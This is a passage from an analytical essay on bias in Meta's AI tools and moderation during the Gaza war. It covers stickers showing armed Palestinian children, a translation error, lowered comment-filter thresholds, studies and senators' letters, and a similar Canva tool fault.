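The prompt behind this failure was a single common word, "Jew", and associating Jews with money is among the oldest antisemitic stereotypes. Any routine test of the generator using the names of major religious groups should have caught it. Nine months after the Guardian's article, Meta either had no such test for stickers or had one that missed this.

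### Muse Image

In July 2026, Meta added a new image generator, Muse Image, to the same apps. It makes and edits pictures from prompts and sketches, according to The News International. On WhatsApp it works inside chats with the Meta AI assistant, and on Instagram it powers more than 30 effects for Stories. It launched in a limited number of countries, with a wider release due within weeks.

The News International doesn't mention stickers, so it is unclear whether Muse Image or an older model now draws them. It also gives no test results on how the new generator depicts nationalities or religions. Meta's system card for image generation doesn't help either. In August 2026, a month after Muse Image appeared, it was still dated 27 September 2023.

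## The dispute over bias in Meta's systems and in image generators during the Gaza war

On 3 November 2023 Mehreen Faruqi, an Australian senator and deputy leader of the Greens, called on the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, to investigate the stickers urgently. Her statement, *Meta's racist depictions of gun-wielding Palestinian children needs urgent investigation* (Australian Greens, 2023), described the stickers as an insight into "the racist and Islamophobic criteria being fed into the algorithm". She had already questioned the commissioner at a Senate hearing about other complaints that Meta was censoring posts that supported Palestinians or quietly limiting their reach (shadowbanning), and that Instagram had translated a harmless phrase as "Palestinian terrorists". The commissioner does not appear to have published a reply.

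The Guardian had made the same connection in its original article, according to the excerpt kept by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Most readers therefore learned of the stickers as the latest in a series of complaints about Meta. Whether the stickers belong with the earlier complaints depends on what caused each fault.

### The translation error

The translation error came to light in mid-October, when a TikTok user, ytkingkhan, posted a video of his Instagram profile, which contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God". Instagram's English translation read "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". 404 Media reported that he isn't Palestinian and was checking a fault that a friend had pointed out. When he removed "Palestinian" and the flag, Instagram correctly translated the Arabic as "Thank God",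 which pointed to the word or the flag as the cause.

Besides apologising publicly, Meta treated the error internally as an urgent incident, and an investigation blamed "hallucinations" by a machine learning system, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in The Verge's *Meta’s moderators can’t agree on how to deal with harmful content* (2023). The term "hallucination" doesn't explain why the system produced that particular word.

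Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, gave 404 Media a likely explanation. Modern translation systems process many words together, so one word can affect the translation of its neighbours. If "Palestinian" often appeared near "terrorist" in the training text, the system could add "terrorist" when "Palestinian" appeared beside Arabic script. Nicholas said the system would not "pull that association out of thin air". Both researchers stressed that nobody outside Meta could be certain.

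### The comment filters

Meta's comment filters are different because people set how strict they are. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* that managers tightened the automatic filters on hostile comments after the Hamas attack. Meta normally hid a comment only when its system was at least 80% certain that it broke the rules. It lowered that threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories alone.

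Meta presented the change as an emergency measure. Comments in the region had increased five- to tenfold, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, and the 40% setting had worked well in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt. A Meta spokesperson said that more of the comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to get the same result. Some Muslim employees objected internally that Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world.

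Meta wanted readers in each place to see roughly the same amount of hostile comment, while the employees wanted the same rule applied to each person who wrote a hostile comment. A company may be unable to do both when hostile comments are more common in one place than in another.

The choice of threshold also implies a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Let M be the harm of leaving a hostile comment visible and W the harm of hiding a harmless one. Hiding a comment is the less harmful choice when the probability that it is hostile exceeds

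W / (W + M).

A threshold of 80% makes sense if hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as missing a hostile one. A 40% threshold implies that it is two-thirds as bad, and a 25% threshold one-third as bad. Meta may never have reasoned in these terms, but its settings treated hiding a harmless comment from Ramallah as half as bad as hiding one from Beirut.

The lower setting would also have hidden many harmless comments. If the system's percentages were accurate, between 60% and 75% of the comments it scored from 25% to 40% broke no rule. Meta hid comments in that range only when they came from the Palestinian territories. But the percentages may not have been accurate, because Schechner and colleagues reported that Meta's tools struggled with Palestinian Arabic and sometimes had too little Hebrew data to work well. If Meta used those tools to count hostile comments, it may have undercounted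 the ones in Hebrew, which would weaken its comparison between the two places.

### Warren's questions

On 14 December 2023 the American senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the thresholds, the translation error and comments that Instagram had hidden because they contained a Palestinian flag emoji. She did not mention the stickers in the letter, which her office published, although the Guardian had reported on them six weeks earlier. The letter was mainly about the suppression of users' posts, which the stickers did not involve.

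Warren also cited older evidence that Meta's systems handled Arabic badly. In documents published in late 2020, Facebook's engineers found that the company's systems had mislabelled more than three-quarters of the Arabic content they automatically removed for promoting terrorism. Warren asked Meta for figures that would have allowed a proper comparison: how many posts it had removed in Arabic, Hebrew and English, what share each number represented, and how many of the removals it reversed on appeal.

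Meta replied on 29 January 2024 without giving those figures. It disclosed that it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million pieces of content in Hebrew and Arabic in the nine days after the attack, but did not separate the two languages, according to a second letter, sent in March by Warren and Senator Bernie Sanders (Office of Elizabeth Warren, 2024). Warren told The Intercept (2024) that Meta insisted it had not discriminated against Palestinian content while refusing to provide data to support the claim.

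The lack of data doesn't prove discrimination. But Meta could have tested the charge with its own records, and its critics could not.

### Two studies of Meta's moderation

The best evidence from inside the company predates the war. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to review its handling of content during the fighting of May 2021. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022) found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta had also let through too much hostile Hebrew content, largely because it had no Hebrew classifier, a program trained to recognise such speech.

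BSR found what it called unintentional bias, but did not find intentional bias. The Intercept (2022) quotes its finding that Meta's policies and practices, combined with outside circumstances, affected the rights of Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. Meta could therefore deny any intent to silence Palestinians while its own consultants reported that its systems disadvantaged them. Rights groups largely welcomed the study, but their first caveat, in a statement carried by the free-expression network IFEX, concerned the distinction between intentional and unintentional bias.

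The distinction between intended and unintended bias is harder to maintain once a company knows about the bias. In its 2022 response, Meta committed to ten of BSR's 21 recommendations, partly committed to four, was still assessing six and declined one. It said none of this was an admission. Meta (2024) reported that ten recommendations were still in progress in September 2023, the month before the war. By then Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew, but according to the second Warren letter, the company wasn't using it on Instagram because it didn't work well enough. The original gap may have been unintentional, but by October 2023 Meta had known about it for at least a year. In October 2024 civil society organisations told Meta that its follow-up was still insufficient, according to ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024).

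*The Platformicide of Palestine* (Cristiano, 2026), published in June 2026, analysed a much larger set of 3,520 complaints about Facebook and Instagram from 2021 to 2025. Fabio Cristiano of Utrecht University led the research. Users had submitted the complaints through the website of 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group that campaigns on these issues and had endorsed Warren's first letter. The researchers coded each complaint by the rule Meta had applied, the penalty and Meta's response to any appeal.

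They could identify a rule in only 1,144 cases. Of these, 57% fell under the policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, which Meta designed to deal with terrorism and organised violence. Suspending whole accounts was the most common penalty, used in about a third of all cases. After 7amleh took up the complaints, Meta reversed its decision in 926 cases, or 26%. It left nearly half of 7amleh's appeals unanswered.

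These figures document many apparent mistakes, some of which Meta later accepted. They can't show how often Meta wrongly moderates Palestinian content, because people whose posts stayed up had nothing to report. Cristiano acknowledges this, and that the cases can't show whether Palestinian content fares worse than other content. Only 620 cases came with a screenshot of what the user had posted. His conclusion that Meta's erasure of Palestinians is "intentional" goes well beyond the data, because the number of complaints reveals little about motive.

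Some of the trends also have more than one explanation. Meta acknowledged wrongly removing content in 14 cases before 7 October 2023 and in 248 after it. Cristiano takes this as a sign that moderation became less accurate, which is plausible given the lower thresholds. But Meta may also have become more willing to admit errors once senators and journalists began asking about them. The summary also gives 926 restored cases in one place, but elsewhere 17 before 7 October and 330 after it, which add up to only 347.

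The study does contain one clear example of a rule causing removals. For years Meta treated the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", as praise whenever someone used it about a person on its list of dangerous individuals. Palestinians also use the word to mourn civilians. Meta dropped the blanket rule in July 2024 after criticism from its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions. Cristiano found that complaints about the word then fell. The collection contains only 17 such complaints, so the fall is weak evidence on its own, but Meta had already acknowledged that the rule might be removing too much.

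### One pattern, several causes

Faruqi's phrase about criteria "fed into the algorithm" describes the comment filters better than the stickers, because somebody at Meta chose the 25% threshold and applied it to one territory. The translation system and the sticker generator could have learned from their training data to connect Palestinians with violence, without anyone deciding that they should.

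An investigator looking into the filters would need records that include who approved the lower threshold, what evidence they had and how long it stayed in force. Investigating the stickers would require the training captions and the results of any tests before launch. Meta could restore the 80% threshold by changing a setting, but an association learned by the sticker generator may remain after several attempts to remove it.

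The public errors all connect Palestinians with armed violence, a pattern that unrelated bugs would be unlikely to produce. In 2021 Instagram blocked posts about the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem because Meta had wrongly linked the name to terrorist groups. In October 2023 Meta's translation tool described Palestinians as terrorists, and weeks later its sticker generator drew a Palestinian boy with a rifle. The separate systems, and the people who wrote the rules, could have picked up this connection from English-language writing and news photographs without any coordination.

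Other complaints fit the pattern less well. In October 2023 many users noticed that their Instagram Stories about Palestine were reaching fewer people. Meta blamed a bug that affected every Story re-sharing a Reel or a post, and said it had nothing to do with the subject, according to 404 Media. If so, users who re-shared posts on other subjects had the same problem but less reason to suspect censorship. The public list of errors is also selective, because by November journalists and users were looking for faults that affected Palestinians.

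Bhatia responded to the talk of glitches by saying that Meta had repeatedly released models whose faults affected the same users. She asked how companies evaluate such models before using them. That question is the strongest link between the translation error and the stickers, because a short test would probably have caught either one. A tester needed only to translate "Palestinian" alongside one of the most common phrases in Arabic, or type the word into the sticker tool a few times.

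Language is a weaker link between Meta's moderation errors and the sticker tool's pictures. Meta's difficulties with Palestinian Arabic and Hebrew help explain the moderation errors, and Nicholas suggested that bringing in Arabic-language researchers could help the company find such problems sooner. But the sticker tool accepted only English, so a shortage of Arabic speakers can't explain its picture of an armed boy.

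### Errors in the other direction, and in other tools

Meta's mistakes affected both sides. In late 2023, the Oversight Board gave expedited review to two videos from the war that Meta had removed, one of hostages being kidnapped from Israel and the other from al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. The board overturned both removals, deciding that the videos should stay up behind a warning screen. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they show that Meta also removed evidence of attacks on Israelis under its emergency measures. The closest counterpart in Meta's image tools is the dollar sign that appeared in every sticker for "Jew" in 2024.

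The problem extends beyond Meta. In April 2026 a user of the design company Canva ran a poster reading "cats for Palestine" through its new Magic Layers tool, which is meant to split a flat picture into separately editable parts. The tool changed the text to "cats for Ukraine". Other users got the same substitution, but the tool left "Gaza" unchanged, according to PetaPixel's *Canva’s New AI-Powered Tool Caught Swapping ‘Palestine’ for ‘Ukraine’* (2026).

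This is a cleaner test than the Guardian's because the correct output was known in advance, several people repeated the result, and "Gaza" served as a comparison. The cause is still uncertain. The tool may have redrawn the lettering and substituted a country that appeared more often after "for" in its training data. A rule or instruction about the word "Palestine" could have had the same effect, and that would have been a human decision.

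Canva apologised after its AI tool replaced the word "Palestine" in a design, said it had fixed the fault and announced an audit of how it arose, according to Gizmodo's *Canva Admits Its AI Tool Removed ‘Palestine’ From Designs*. Canva does not appear to have published the results. Gizmodo listed the WhatsApp stickers as a precedent, along with a 2023 complaint that ChatGPT would not give a plain yes to "Should Palestinians be free?" though it did for other peoples. But replacing a word, hedging an answer and drawing Palestinians with guns are different kinds of fault, and the companies used different models, so one company's error is poor evidence about the cause of another's.

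### How much harm a sticker does

The stickers caused what researchers call representational harm, which means depicting a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, whether or not anyone loses a service. The Palestinian who typed "Palestinian" still got four stickers, and the harm was in what they showed. Hiding a comment or suspending an account, by contrast, takes something away from its owner.

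One can reasonably object that this matters little. The feature had reached few people, the pictures were small cartoons, and nobody else saw one unless the user sent it. None of the reports identifies anyone who thought worse of Palestinians because of a sticker. A journalist in Gaza who loses an Instagram account during the war suffers harm that is far more serious and easier to measure, and a regulator with limited staff would have good reason to look at account suspensions first.

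The objection is weaker for the people most likely to type the prompt. Someone who asks for a Palestinian boy may well want a picture of their own child, or of a child they are worried about. They asked for nothing violent, but Meta's product produced a picture of a fighter. The timing made this worse, because thousands of civilians were being killed in Gaza and a picture of an armed child suggests that children there are combatants.

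The small audience was also temporary, because Meta was still extending the feature to more users. If one request in ten returned an armed Palestinian, a thousand requests would produce about 100 such results and a million would produce about 100,000.
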